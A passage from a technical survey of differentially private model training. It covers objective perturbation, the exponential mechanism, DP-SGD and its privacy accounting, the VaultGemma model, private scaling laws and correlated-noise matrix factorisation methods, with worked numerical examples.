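At this scale, the noise can leave the polynomial without a minimum. One record contributes up to 9.8 to the coefficients in total absolute value, so replacing it changes them by at most 19.6. At ε = 1, Laplace noise of that scale gives the average loss random curvature of about −0.04 in the worst direction. The records and the regulariser together add only about 0.015 if the curvature is evenly spread, so the noisy polynomial then falls without limit in some directions. The developer can fix this by regularising more after adding the noise, but that pulls the weights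 towards zero.

The Taylor expansion adds an error that more data cannot remove. At m = 3, the logistic loss is 0.05 and the polynomial gives 0.32.

Habib, Chou and Kim (2025), in *Stabilization of Perturbed Loss Function*, extend perturbation of the training objective to autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. Each user has their own encoder, and all users share one decoder. Their method, SPOF, adds Laplace noise to the coefficients of a second-order expansion of the loss, and adds a constant to the decoder's weights to stabilise training. On Fitbit data, Habib and colleagues report up to 3.5% higher reconstruction accuracy and up to 57.2% less training time than a version of DP-SGD that uses Laplace noise instead of the usual Gaussian noise.

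Two problems undermine the comparison. The privacy proof covers the noisy coefficients, but these multiply a quantity that the encoder computes from the user's original data. The trained weights therefore depend on the data through a quantity with no added noise, so post-processing does not protect them. One second derivative in the expansion also has the wrong sign. The correct quadratic coefficient is ⅛ for every input, but the printed one is negative for inputs below 0.5, so the approximate loss can fall without limit.

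### Sampling the weights

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, adds no noise to any computed quantity. It draws the weights at random from a region, with probability

P(w) ∝ exp(ε · U(D, w) / (2ΔU))

where the utility U is usually the negative loss and ΔU is the most that U can change when one record changes. This gives pure ε-differential privacy.

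In the worked example, suppose the holder allows weights of length up to 3. One record's loss can then vary by at most 3, so ΔU is 0.0003. Near the minimum the distribution is roughly normal, and the expected increase in the loss is about dΔU/ε, or 0.015. This is about twice the increase from output perturbation and four times that from objective perturbation. It grows with the width of the allowed region, and the other two methods do not need such a region.

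Drawing exactly from this distribution is generally infeasible for neural networks, and an approximate sampler needs its own privacy proof. In *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*, Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by replacing the loss on the private data with a quadratic approximation around the pretrained weights and restricting the new weights to a ball of radius R around the pretrained ones. The target is then a normal distribution cut off at the edge of the ball, which they can sample directly.

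For datasets of at least N records, the sensitivity is at most (2Rg + R²H)/N, where g and H bound the gradient and curvature of any possible record at the pretrained weights. Because the method also becomes less practical as the number of weights grows, large models need a random projection onto fewer dimensions. Tran and colleagues report results competitive with other private fine-tuning methods on MNIST and on MIMIC, a clinical dataset. They suggest estimating the sensitivity bound from the training data. Such an estimate depends on private information and does not cover records outside the dataset, so the formal guarantee requires bounds that hold for every possible record.

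Tran and colleagues treat the exponential mechanism as an alternative to adding noise to the input, objective, gradients or output. For a quadratic loss with curvature matrix H, and ignoring the cut-off, the mechanism draws weights from a normal distribution centred on the minimiser with covariance (2ΔU/ε)H⁻¹. Adding zero-mean normal noise with that covariance to the trained weights gives the same distribution. So does adding a linear term to the loss before minimising it, if the term's coefficients are drawn from a zero-mean normal distribution with covariance (2ΔU/ε)H.

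## Inner perturbation of the gradients

The privacy proofs for adding noise to the trained weights or the objective require a convex loss. The guarantee for adding noise to the gradients does not, because clipping limits each record's influence at every step. It therefore covers neural networks and holds whether or not training converges.

Ponomareva and colleagues trace the method through three stages. In 2013, Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate added noise to SGD for linear classification, where the loss limits the size of each gradient. In 2014, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta showed that choosing each batch at random strengthens the privacy guarantee, which allows many more steps. They also proved that for convex losses the method reaches the lowest excess risk any private algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. In 2016, *Deep Learning with Differential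 Privacy*, by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, added the gradient clipping that neural networks need and a much tighter bound on the total privacy loss. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, is now the usual way to train a neural network privately.

### DP-SGD step by step

The developer chooses a learning rate η, a number of steps T, an expected batch size L, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ, which gives the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of C. Training starts from random weights and repeats these steps T times:

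1. Choose a random batch. Each of the N records enters it independently with probability q = L/N.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
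5. Move the weights by −η times the result.

The division in step 4 uses the expected batch size because the actual size depends on which records the dataset contains.

Suppose an attacker knows the weights at the start of a step. Adding or removing one record changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C, so step 4 is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. The new weights depend on the data only through the noisy sum, so computing them is post-processing. The next step starts from those weights, and composition allows each computation to depend on earlier results. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker sees the weights after every step. Abadi and colleagues also allow the attacker to control all the other training records.

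Developers can therefore publish intermediate weights, average them to improve accuracy, or replace step 5 with another update rule such as Adam, all without further privacy loss. They cannot use batch normalisation unchanged, because it lets one record alter the gradients of the others in its batch.

The same algorithm can protect a person who contributed many examples. Ponomareva and colleagues describe DP-FedAvg, which trains a copy of the model on a user's data for a few steps, clips the total change in the weights, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped changes across users. The privacy unit is the unit whose contribution is clipped, which here is the user.

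### The bias from clipping

Developers often clip gradients to keep training stable, even when they have no interest in privacy. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, an introduction for practitioners, points out that they normally clip the average over the batch, which does not limit any one record's influence. Suppose 99 records have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 1,000. The outlier contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, and the others contribute at most 0.99 between them. The average therefore points almost entirely in the outlier's direction, and clipping it does not change that direction. If the algorithm instead clips each gradient to length 1 before averaging, the outlier contributes a vector of length 0.01.

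Clipping each gradient can move the point where training settles. For example, a model with a single weight w can estimate an average by minimising ½(w − x)² over the records, so the gradient for one record is w − x. If 90% of the records are 0 and 10% are 20, the average is 2. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the clipped gradient at w = 2 is +1 for the zeros and −1 for the others. These average 0.8, which pushes w down until the clipped gradients balance at about w = 0.11. More data does not correct this error, because it comes from the clipping rather than the noise.

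The bias from clipping disappears if the gradients are spread symmetrically around their mean, because the errors on the two sides cancel. A 2020 study cited by Ponomareva and colleagues found nearly symmetric gradients in image classifiers trained with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR. Under this kind of assumption, DP-SGD approaches a point where the gradient is zero. For non-convex losses in general, DP-SGD is not guaranteed to reach the best weights and can diverge.

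A smaller C means less noise but more bias. In the worked example, C = 1 clips no gradients, because the logistic gradient has norm at most 1. Setting C to 0.5 would halve the noise. The norm of a logistic gradient is the norm of the feature vector times the probability the model gives to the wrong label, so for feature vectors of norm 1, C = 0.5 would clip the gradients of exactly the records that the model misclassifies.

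In deep learning, developers often choose a clipping norm C so small that the algorithm clips most gradients. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose such a C in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* and checked that most gradients were clipped. Nearly every example's gradient then has the same norm, and only the directions differ.

### The worked example with 100 full-data steps

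The simplest version of the algorithm uses all 10,000 records at every step. The average clipped gradient has the same sensitivity as the average feature vector, 0.0002. Under zCDP, 100 such steps share the budget of ρ ≈ 0.0208, so each step needs noise of 49 times the sensitivity, or 0.0098 per coordinate. The gradient of the regularisation term does not depend on the data, so it needs neither clipping nor noise.

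Over 50 coordinates, the noise vector typically has length 0.07. At the starting point w = 0, the average gradient can be as long as 0.5, so the first steps mostly go in the right direction. The noise matters more near the minimum, where the true gradient is small.

Later steps shrink the errors of earlier ones. If the curvature is 0.015 in every direction, as assumed for objective perturbation, and the learning rate is 2, each step reduces the distance to the minimum by 3%. After 100 steps, about 5% of the starting distance remains, and the accumulated noise in the weights has a standard deviation of about 0.08 per coordinate, compared with 0.097 for output perturbation.

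The methods differ more in how much noise they add when the developer regularises less. At λ = 0.001, output perturbation needs noise of 0.97 per coordinate. The gradient's sensitivity does not depend on λ, so the noise at each step of inner perturbation stays at 0.0098. With a learning rate of 5, which again gives a 3% reduction per step, the final weights have noise of about 0.2.

### What random batches change

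On large datasets, computing each gradient step on a random batch instead of the full data reduces computation. The random sampling also adds privacy, an effect called amplification by subsampling, because each record enters a batch only with probability q and an attacker does not know which steps used it.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome when the record is not in the batch. If the step is ε-differentially private for the records in its batch, the probability when the record is in it is at most e^ε · P₀. Since the record is there only with probability q, the overall probability is at most

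(1 − q) · P₀ + q · e^ε · P₀ = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀

The step therefore has a privacy loss of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) with respect to the whole dataset. Amplification reduces ε by a larger factor when the step is already fairly private. With q = 0.01, it reduces ε = 1 to 0.017, a factor of nearly 60, but ε = 5 only to 0.91.

With 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtain ε ≈ 1.26 under the add-or-remove convention. On a dataset of 10,000 records, each batch would hold about 100 records, and with clipping norm C = 1 the noise on the average gradient would be 4/100 = 0.04 per coordinate. If all 10,000 steps used the whole dataset, the same guarantee would need noise of 0.039. Random batches thus reduce the computation by a factor of 100 and raise the noise by about 2%.

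This advantage depends on the sampling being random and secret. If the holder went through the records in a fixed order that the attacker knew, each record would take part in 100 of the 10,000 steps. With the same noise, ε would be about 15 instead of 1.26.

Shrinking the batch adds little noise to the average gradient until the noise multiplier σ falls to around 1. Well above that level, the σ required for a given privacy guarantee is proportional to the batch size L, so the noise on the average, σC/L, hardly depends on L. Below it, the required σ barely falls as batches shrink, so halving the batch nearly doubles the noise on the average. Developers training large models usually work in this range, which is why they want batches far larger than ordinary training uses. According to McKenna and colleagues, increasing the batch size stops helping at a size roughly proportional to N√(ε/T).

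### Adding up the privacy loss

The ε of 1.26 reported by Abadi and colleagues depends as much on the privacy accounting as on sampling. For the same training run, the strong composition theorem, the best general tool at the time, gives ε ≈ 9.34.

The privacy loss of an outcome o of a mechanism M is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets D and D′, ln(P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o]). It is random because the outcome is random. Losses from successive steps add up, and a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the total exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Summarising each step as a pair (ε, δ) discards most of the information about how large the step's loss usually is.

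Their moments accountant keeps more of it. For a range of values of λ (here a free parameter, not the regularisation strength), it computes the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · loss) at each step. These logarithms add up over the steps to a total α(λ), and Markov's inequality then gives

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε)

For Gaussian noise on full-data steps, α(λ) = ρλ(λ + 1), and minimising over λ reproduces the conversion from zCDP to ε and δ. The accountant's advantage is that it also handles random batches. Later versions do the same calculation using Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the Rényi divergence at each order separately.

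Markov's inequality is loose, and newer accountants avoid it by storing the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. They combine the distributions of all the steps numerically and compute δ from the result. Ponomareva and colleagues compare this approach with Rényi accounting for a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. After one pass over the data, Rényi accounting gives ε = 1.2 and privacy loss distributions give 0.59. After 100 passes, they give 4.95 and 4.62.

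In the worked example, one hundred full-data Gaussian steps reveal exactly as much as a single release with a tenth of the noise, so the exact test for the Gaussian mechanism applies. With this test, noise of 37.3 times the sensitivity is enough at each step, so the noise here also falls, from 0.0098 to 0.0075 for the same ε and δ.

All these calculations assume that the training code samples examples at random as the theorem requires, but often it does not. Large datasets do not fit in memory, so many training pipelines shuffle the data and pass over it, or shuffle only within a small buffer. Ponomareva and colleagues describe training this way and reporting the ε for random sampling as common but inaccurate. Shuffling also amplifies privacy, but its known guarantees are weaker than those for random sampling. A developer who cannot sample at random can instead correlate the noise across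 steps, which gives a guarantee that does not require random sampling.

### VaultGemma

The largest openly released language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD is Google's VaultGemma, from September 2025. It has one billion parameters and learned from the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as the non-private Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens in all. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), lists these settings:

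| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |

The noise on the averaged gradient is 0.614C/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ C per coordinate. Over a billion coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C. In the worked example, the length was 0.07 with C = 1. The noise vector is shorter here, despite having 20 million times as many coordinates, because the batch is much larger. With the same multiplier and batches of 1,000 sequences, it would be about 19C long, while the average of the clipped gradients can be at most C long.

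With a noise multiplier of 0.614, a single step has an ε of about 11 for a record known to be in the batch, which is very little privacy. If the full 13 trillion tokens were available for sampling, they made about 12.7 billion sequences, and each entered a given batch with a probability of about 4 in 100,000. The amplification formula then lowers the ε of one step to about 1.4, but adding this up over 100,000 steps would give a total too large to be a useful guarantee. The reported ε of 2.0 is possible because a loss near 1.4 occurs only when the sequence is in the batch and the noise takes an extremely unlikely value. The VaultGemma analysis used privacy loss distributions, which count such events at their true probability.

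In the Google Research article *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) report that the team first loaded the data in uniform batches and then switched to random sampling to reduce the noise. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, but the hardware runs fastest on fixed ones. The team therefore padded small batches and trimmed large ones, a method called truncated Poisson subsampling. According to the technical report, 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time over 64 rounds per step, for a maximum batch size of 524,288 sequences. This is almost nine standard deviations above the expected batch size, so trimming should practically never happen, and padding takes up about 1% of the maximum.

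The ε = 2 guarantee protects individual sequences rather than whole documents or users. The developers packed short documents together and split long ones, so a long document spans many protected sequences. Their sampling could also repeat a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats identical sequences as separate units. For seven copies, the standard group privacy bound gives only ε = 14, with δ rising to about 0.00002. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level privacy would be better where the data can be matched to users.

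VaultGemma sets δ to about 1/n, roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 12.7 billion sequences, although the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. It also uses the earlier Gemma models' tokenizer, which Google built without differential privacy, so the guarantee for the weights does not cover anything the tokenizer's vocabulary might reveal about the text used to build it.

### What the scaling laws recommend

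A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. For ordinary language models, a widely used rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues worked out the equivalent for DP-SGD, which is also limited by the privacy budget and the number of people in the dataset.

They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They measured how the loss depends on the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio σ/L, which is the noise on the average gradient when C = 1. A privacy accountant can calculate this ratio for any ε, dataset size and batch size, so they didn't have to train a model for each combination of the three.

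Their main finding is that, for the same amount of computation, a private model should be much smaller than a non-private one and trained with much larger batches. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ for the best non-private model. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private configurations usually process 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

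A larger batch spreads the same noise over more examples, while each added parameter is another coordinate that needs noise. McKenna and colleagues compared configurations that use the same 10¹⁹ operations on data from ten million people. A 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, close to what the scaling rule for non-private training recommends, performed very badly at most privacy levels. Configurations chosen with their scaling law matched the best of three such baselines with a fifth of the computation.

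Extra computation also stops helping at some point, which does not happen in the same way without differential privacy. The table shows selected results for how much computation it takes for the loss to level off and how best to allocate that computation.

| People | ε | Operations | Parameters | Steps | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 2,500 | 8,200 | 5.89 |
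| 10⁷ | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 3.73 |
| 10⁷ | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 10⁷ | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 10⁸ | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 94,000 | 880,000 | 1.36 |

More data can lower the loss as much as a weaker privacy guarantee does. Training on data from a hundred million people at ε = 4 gives the same loss as training on ten million at ε = 64, a value that offers hardly any formal protection. Raising only one of the three budgets (privacy, data or computation) brings diminishing returns, but raising two together keeps reducing the noise.

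Some of these figures are less exact than they look. The optimum is 330 million parameters at several very different budgets, which is close to 335 million, one of the few model sizes that McKenna and colleagues trained. Their fitted function interpolates between those sizes, so it may bias the optimum towards them. They also trained with real batches of only 1,024 sequences and assumed that the noise-batch ratio captures the effect of larger batches. When they checked this on the smallest model, the real batch size still mattered, and smaller batches surprisingly gave a lower loss at higher noise levels.

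The approach nevertheless predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. The VaultGemma team had refitted the law for the new model, using seven learning rates and five training lengths for each configuration. The team also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which freed computation for larger batches.

### What private training costs in computation

DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, but ordinary training code computes only the gradient of the whole batch, using a few large matrix products that GPUs handle very efficiently. Some early DP-SGD software processed one example at a time and lost most of that speed. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues still described computing per-example gradients as the slowest part of the algorithm.

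Memory is the other difficulty. One gradient for a billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, so storing the gradients of an entire VaultGemma batch would take about 2 petabytes. Software avoids this by computing a few gradients at a time, clipping them, adding them to a running sum and discarding them. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google library with tools for this, and the VaultGemma team used parts of the library. Each of the 64 rounds in a VaultGemma training step also added its own share of the noise.

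With such software, clipping and noise add little computation per example. McKenna and colleagues argue that clipping takes only simple operations on each coordinate, that the number of these operations does not grow with the length of the text, and that the computation needed to draw the noise does not depend on the batch size. Almost all the computation then goes into the same matrix products as in ordinary training. Hugging Face's model card for *vaultgemma 1b* nevertheless refers to a "significant computational overhead".

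Most of that overhead comes from the number of examples. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to about four passes over its data, or 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the formula McKenna and colleagues use, this took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models of similar size from roughly five years earlier.

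The scaling laws also show why developers cannot easily train larger private models. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations. A model ten times larger would need more people's data, a larger ε and more computation, and few organisations hold text from that many people.

### Larger models since VaultGemma

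No differentially private language model trained from scratch and larger than VaultGemma seems to have appeared in 2026. In January, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) described VaultGemma as the first one-billion-parameter language model trained privately from scratch. In September, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used it to study the effects of private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) did the same in November, alongside three non-private models of one to two billion parameters.

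Work at Google has moved towards fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to fine-tune models on their own data. With fine-tuning, DP-SGD can handle larger models because it doesn't have to train all the weights. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, at ε = 8 and ε = 16. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so only those matrices need clipped gradients and noise.

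The guarantee from private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data. Anything the original model memorised during non-private pretraining stays in its frozen weights, and the VaultGemma paper warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

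## Correlated noise across training steps

DP-SGD draws fresh noise for every gradient, but the model never depends on one noisy gradient alone. With a constant learning rate η, the weights after t steps are

wₜ = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ)

The noise in the weights is the learning rate η times the noise in a running sum of gradients. A developer can reduce it by choosing noise that partly cancels in the sum. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory.

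### Why the error grows as √T

Suppose each record enters only one batch. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that hides one record's influence on one gradient at the chosen ε and δ. If the developer adds independent noise of this size to each gradient, the variances add, so after T steps the noise in the sum of the gradients has standard deviation √T·σ.

The developer could instead add independent noise to each running sum, so that errors don't accumulate. But a record's gradient enters every sum from its own step onwards, so a record in the first batch shifts all T sums. The L2 norm of these shifts taken together is √T times that of the shift in one gradient. Every sum, including the first, then needs noise with standard deviation √T·σ.

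In the worked example, one pass through the records in a fixed order could use 100 batches of 100 records. Replacing a record changes one average gradient by at most 2/100 = 0.02, so σ is 0.097 per coordinate. Either approach leaves noise of 0.97 per coordinate in the final sum.

### The matrix mechanism

Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix G, and let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The rows of AG are the running sums. The matrix mechanism, which Chao Li, Gerome Miklau and colleagues developed for answering many database queries together, factors A into a product BC and releases

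B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ = A(G + C⁻¹Z)

where the entries of Z are independent Gaussian noise. (C is a matrix here, not the clipping norm.) The release is private because CG + Z is the Gaussian mechanism and multiplying by B is post-processing. One record changes one row of G, and C spreads that change down one of its columns. The entries of Z therefore need a standard deviation of σ times the length of C's longest column.

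The error in the running sums is BZ, so the worst error is

σ × (longest row of B) × (longest column of C)

To train with the mechanism, the developer runs DP-SGD as before but adds row t of C⁻¹Z to gradient t. B and C have zeros above the diagonal, so each step uses only noise from that step and earlier ones.

During training, each gradient also depends on the earlier weights, and so on earlier records. Sergey Denisov and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with Gaussian noise, the privacy guarantee is the same as if all the weights had been fixed in advance.

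### Four steps by hand

A good choice is to set both B and C to the square root of A. For four steps, the first column of C is 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16, and each later column is the previous one shifted down by one row. Multiplying C by itself gives A. For example, the last entry in the first column of the product is 5/16 + 3/16 + 3/16 + 5/16 = 1.

Inverting C gives the noise for each gradient, where z₁ to z₄ are independent draws:

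- Step 1: z₁
- Step 2: z₂ − (1/2)z₁
- Step 3: z₃ − (1/2)z₂ − (1/8)z₁
- Step 4: z₄ − (1/2)z₃ − (1/8)z₂ − (1/16)z₁

Adding the four lines leaves z₄ + (1/2)z₃ + (3/8)z₂ + (5/16)z₁. Less than a third of the first draw remains in the sum.

The draws must be larger than in DP-SGD, because an attacker who sees all the noisy gradients can add them up and benefit from the same cancellation. The longest column of C has length √(1 + 1/4 + 9/64 + 25/256) ≈ 1.22, so each draw has a standard deviation of 1.22σ. The table gives the noise in each running sum, in multiples of σ.

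| After step | Independent noise on gradients | Independent noise on every sum | Square-root factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.49 |

Correlated noise gives a less accurate running sum of gradients than DP-SGD does after the first step, but a more accurate one from the second step onwards. Each individual gradient is noisier than in DP-SGD, by a factor of 1.22 to 1.37. Pillutla and colleagues show the same trade-off over 40 steps of a two-dimensional problem whose true gradient never changes. Correlated noise raised the average error of the individual gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut that of the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

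The advantage of correlated noise grows with the number of steps, T. In a simple scheme, step t adds zₜ − λzₜ₋₁ for a fixed λ. If λ is 1 − 1/√T, the error grows as the fourth root of T instead of √T. With 100 steps and λ = 0.9, the worst error is 3.2σ instead of 10σ. The square-root factorisation reduces it to 2.5σ, and its error grows only in proportion to ln T. In the worked example, this factorisation reduces the noise in the final sum from 0.97 to about 0.25.

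These figures include only the noise that the developer adds directly. On a curved loss, later gradients push the weights back towards the minimum, so the error in the sums is only a proxy for the trained model's accuracy.

### A second meaning of "input" and "output" perturbation

Pillutla and colleagues call the choice C = I, where I is the identity matrix, "input perturbation". It leaves the noise uncorrelated across steps and gives DP-SGD. They call C = A "output perturbation". It adds independent noise to every running sum, so each step adds a fresh draw to the gradient and subtracts the previous draw in full. The names refer to the summation, which has gradients as inputs and running sums as outputs.

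Both are inner perturbation in the three-family division because the noise enters during training. Reading "input perturbation" in these papers as noise on the training records would wrongly suggest that DP-SGD protects data from the party that trains the model.

The second name is also easy to confuse with adding noise to the trained weights. For one pass over a smooth convex loss with a small constant learning rate, adding noise to the trained weights requires √T times less noise than C = A. But C = A protects every iterate and does not require convexity.

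### Tree aggregation and DP-FTRL

Two groups of researchers proposed the first correlated noise for running sums in 2010 and 2011, using a binary tree for private counting. With eight gradients as the leaves, each node above them holds the sum of the leaves below it. The data holder adds independent noise to every node. Any running sum then needs only a few nodes. For example, the sum of the first seven gradients is the node for gradients 1 to 4, plus the node for 5 and 6, plus leaf 7.

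With T steps, a running sum uses at most log₂T nodes of the binary tree, and each gradient enters log₂T + 1 of them. The standard deviation of the noise in any running sum is therefore at most σ√(log₂T · (log₂T + 1)), or about 10.5σ for 1,024 steps, compared with 32σ for independent noise.

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) used the tree to train neural networks. Its algorithm, DP-FTRL, is named after "follow the regularised leader", an optimisation method that chooses each new set of weights from the sum of all past gradients and a penalty for moving far from the start. With a squared penalty and no constraints on the weights, this method produces the same iterates as SGD. Many later papers therefore use "DP-FTRL" for any DP-SGD with correlated noise.

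DP-FTRL's privacy proof does not rely on random batches, so the records can arrive in any order. This helps when the developer cannot control who takes part in a training step. Google has used DP-FTRL since February 2022 to train language models on data from phones, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

### Better factorisations and their cost

The tree is one factorisation among many, and a developer can search numerically for the best one. The best factorisation has a worst error between σ·ln(2T + 1)/π and σ(1 + ln T/π). Pillutla and colleagues calculated the worst error of several methods for a single pass, also in multiples of σ.

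| Steps | DP-SGD, or noise on every sum | Improved tree | Buffered Toeplitz | Square root | Numerical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.70 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.32 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 5.9 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| 8,192 | 90.5 | 7.4 | 3.94 | 3.94 | not computed |

The square root comes close to the optimum, but each step combines the noise from all earlier steps. With a billion weights, the last of 10,000 steps would combine 10,000 vectors of a billion numbers each. The buffered linear Toeplitz mechanism, or BLT, avoids this by approximating the square root's coefficients with a few exponentially decaying sequences. It can update each decaying sum from its previous value, so it stores only one vector, called a buffer, per sequence. Four buffers give nearly the same error as the square root and take up 16 gigabytes for a billion weights.

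Banded factorisations limit how far the nonzero matrix entries extend below the diagonal. *Banded Square Root Matrix Factorization for Differentially Private Model Training* (Kalinin and Lampert, 2024) keeps only the first b diagonals of the square root, which requires storing b − 1 earlier noise vectors. In a single pass over the data, using fewer bands increases the error. Banding helps over several passes and with random batches.

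Newer methods put the bands in C⁻¹ instead, so the noise at each step depends only on the last few independent draws. The computer can regenerate these draws rather than store them, by saving the short internal state of its deterministic random number generator. *DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest possible band, subtracting a fraction λ of the previous step's draw, and needs essentially the same memory as DP-SGD.

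*Beyond Square Roots* (Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to wider bands by replacing the square root with an adjustable power γ. At γ = 0 nothing cancels, and larger values cancel more of the most recent noise. In the paper's image experiments at ε = 8, the best γ was 0.95 with one earlier noise draw, 0.85 with three and 0.45 with 63. The square root, γ = 0.5, is therefore a poor choice when the band is narrow.

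### Several passes over the data

Most training uses each record more than once, so one record changes several rows of G. Suppose training makes k passes over the data, each with b batches in the same order. Independent noise then gives a typical error in the running sums of about k√(b/2)·σ, while the best factorisations reach an error of order k + √k·ln T. Correlated noise can therefore reduce the error most when each pass has many small batches.

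Correlating the noise cannot make the final sum more accurate when every step uses the full dataset. A record's gradients could change in the same direction at every step, shifting the sum of T gradients by T times the single-step sensitivity. Any method needs noise of Tσ in the sum to hide that shift, and independent noise already achieves this. In the worked example, the 100 full-data steps leave noise of about 0.098 in the final sum, less than half the 0.25 from one pass with correlated noise, but they compute 100 times as many gradients.

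### Combining correlation with random batches

Random batches also allow less noise. For one pass over the worked example in batches of about 100, a rough calculation gives a noise multiplier of about 1 with random sampling, which leaves noise of about 0.1 in the final sum. So at ε = 1, random batches with independent noise do better than fixed-order batches with correlated noise.

A developer would like both savings, but the usual accountants add up the privacy losses of separate steps, and correlated noise makes the steps dependent. Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, compare ways to choose batches that keep the analysis manageable for a matrix C with b bands:

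- **Cyclic Poisson sampling** splits the data into b groups and samples each batch from one group in turn. A record's appearances are then at least b steps apart and affect separate parts of CG. But the groups are b times smaller than the dataset, so the sampling probability has to be b times higher, which weakens the privacy gain.
- **Balls-in-bins sampling** assigns each record one random position in the pass and reuses it in every pass.
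- **b-min-sep sampling**, their own proposal, samples from all records except those that took part in the previous b − 1 steps.

The privacy loss under b-min-sep sampling has no simple formula, so Dong and Ganesh estimate it by simulating many runs and add a safety margin for the simulation error. Their method gave lower error and higher accuracy than the other two at large ε. At small ε, cyclic Poisson sampling did better, which they attribute entirely to the safety margin. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) computes privacy bounds for balls-in-bins batches without simulation.

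### When correlated noise helps

Correlated noise is most useful when the developer cannot guarantee random batches. Otherwise, its benefit depends on the batch size and ε. McKenna (2024) writes in *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* that correlated noise tends to do better than DP-SGD when batches are smaller, there are fewer passes and ε is near 10. In that range, random batches reduce DP-SGD's noise only slightly.

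Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, training for 20 passes over the data in batches of 512. They used ordinary random sampling for DP-SGD, which gives stronger amplification, and balls-in-bins batches for the correlated methods. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

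| ε | DP-SGD | BLT, four buffers | Adjustable power, 4 bands | Adjustable power, 64 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
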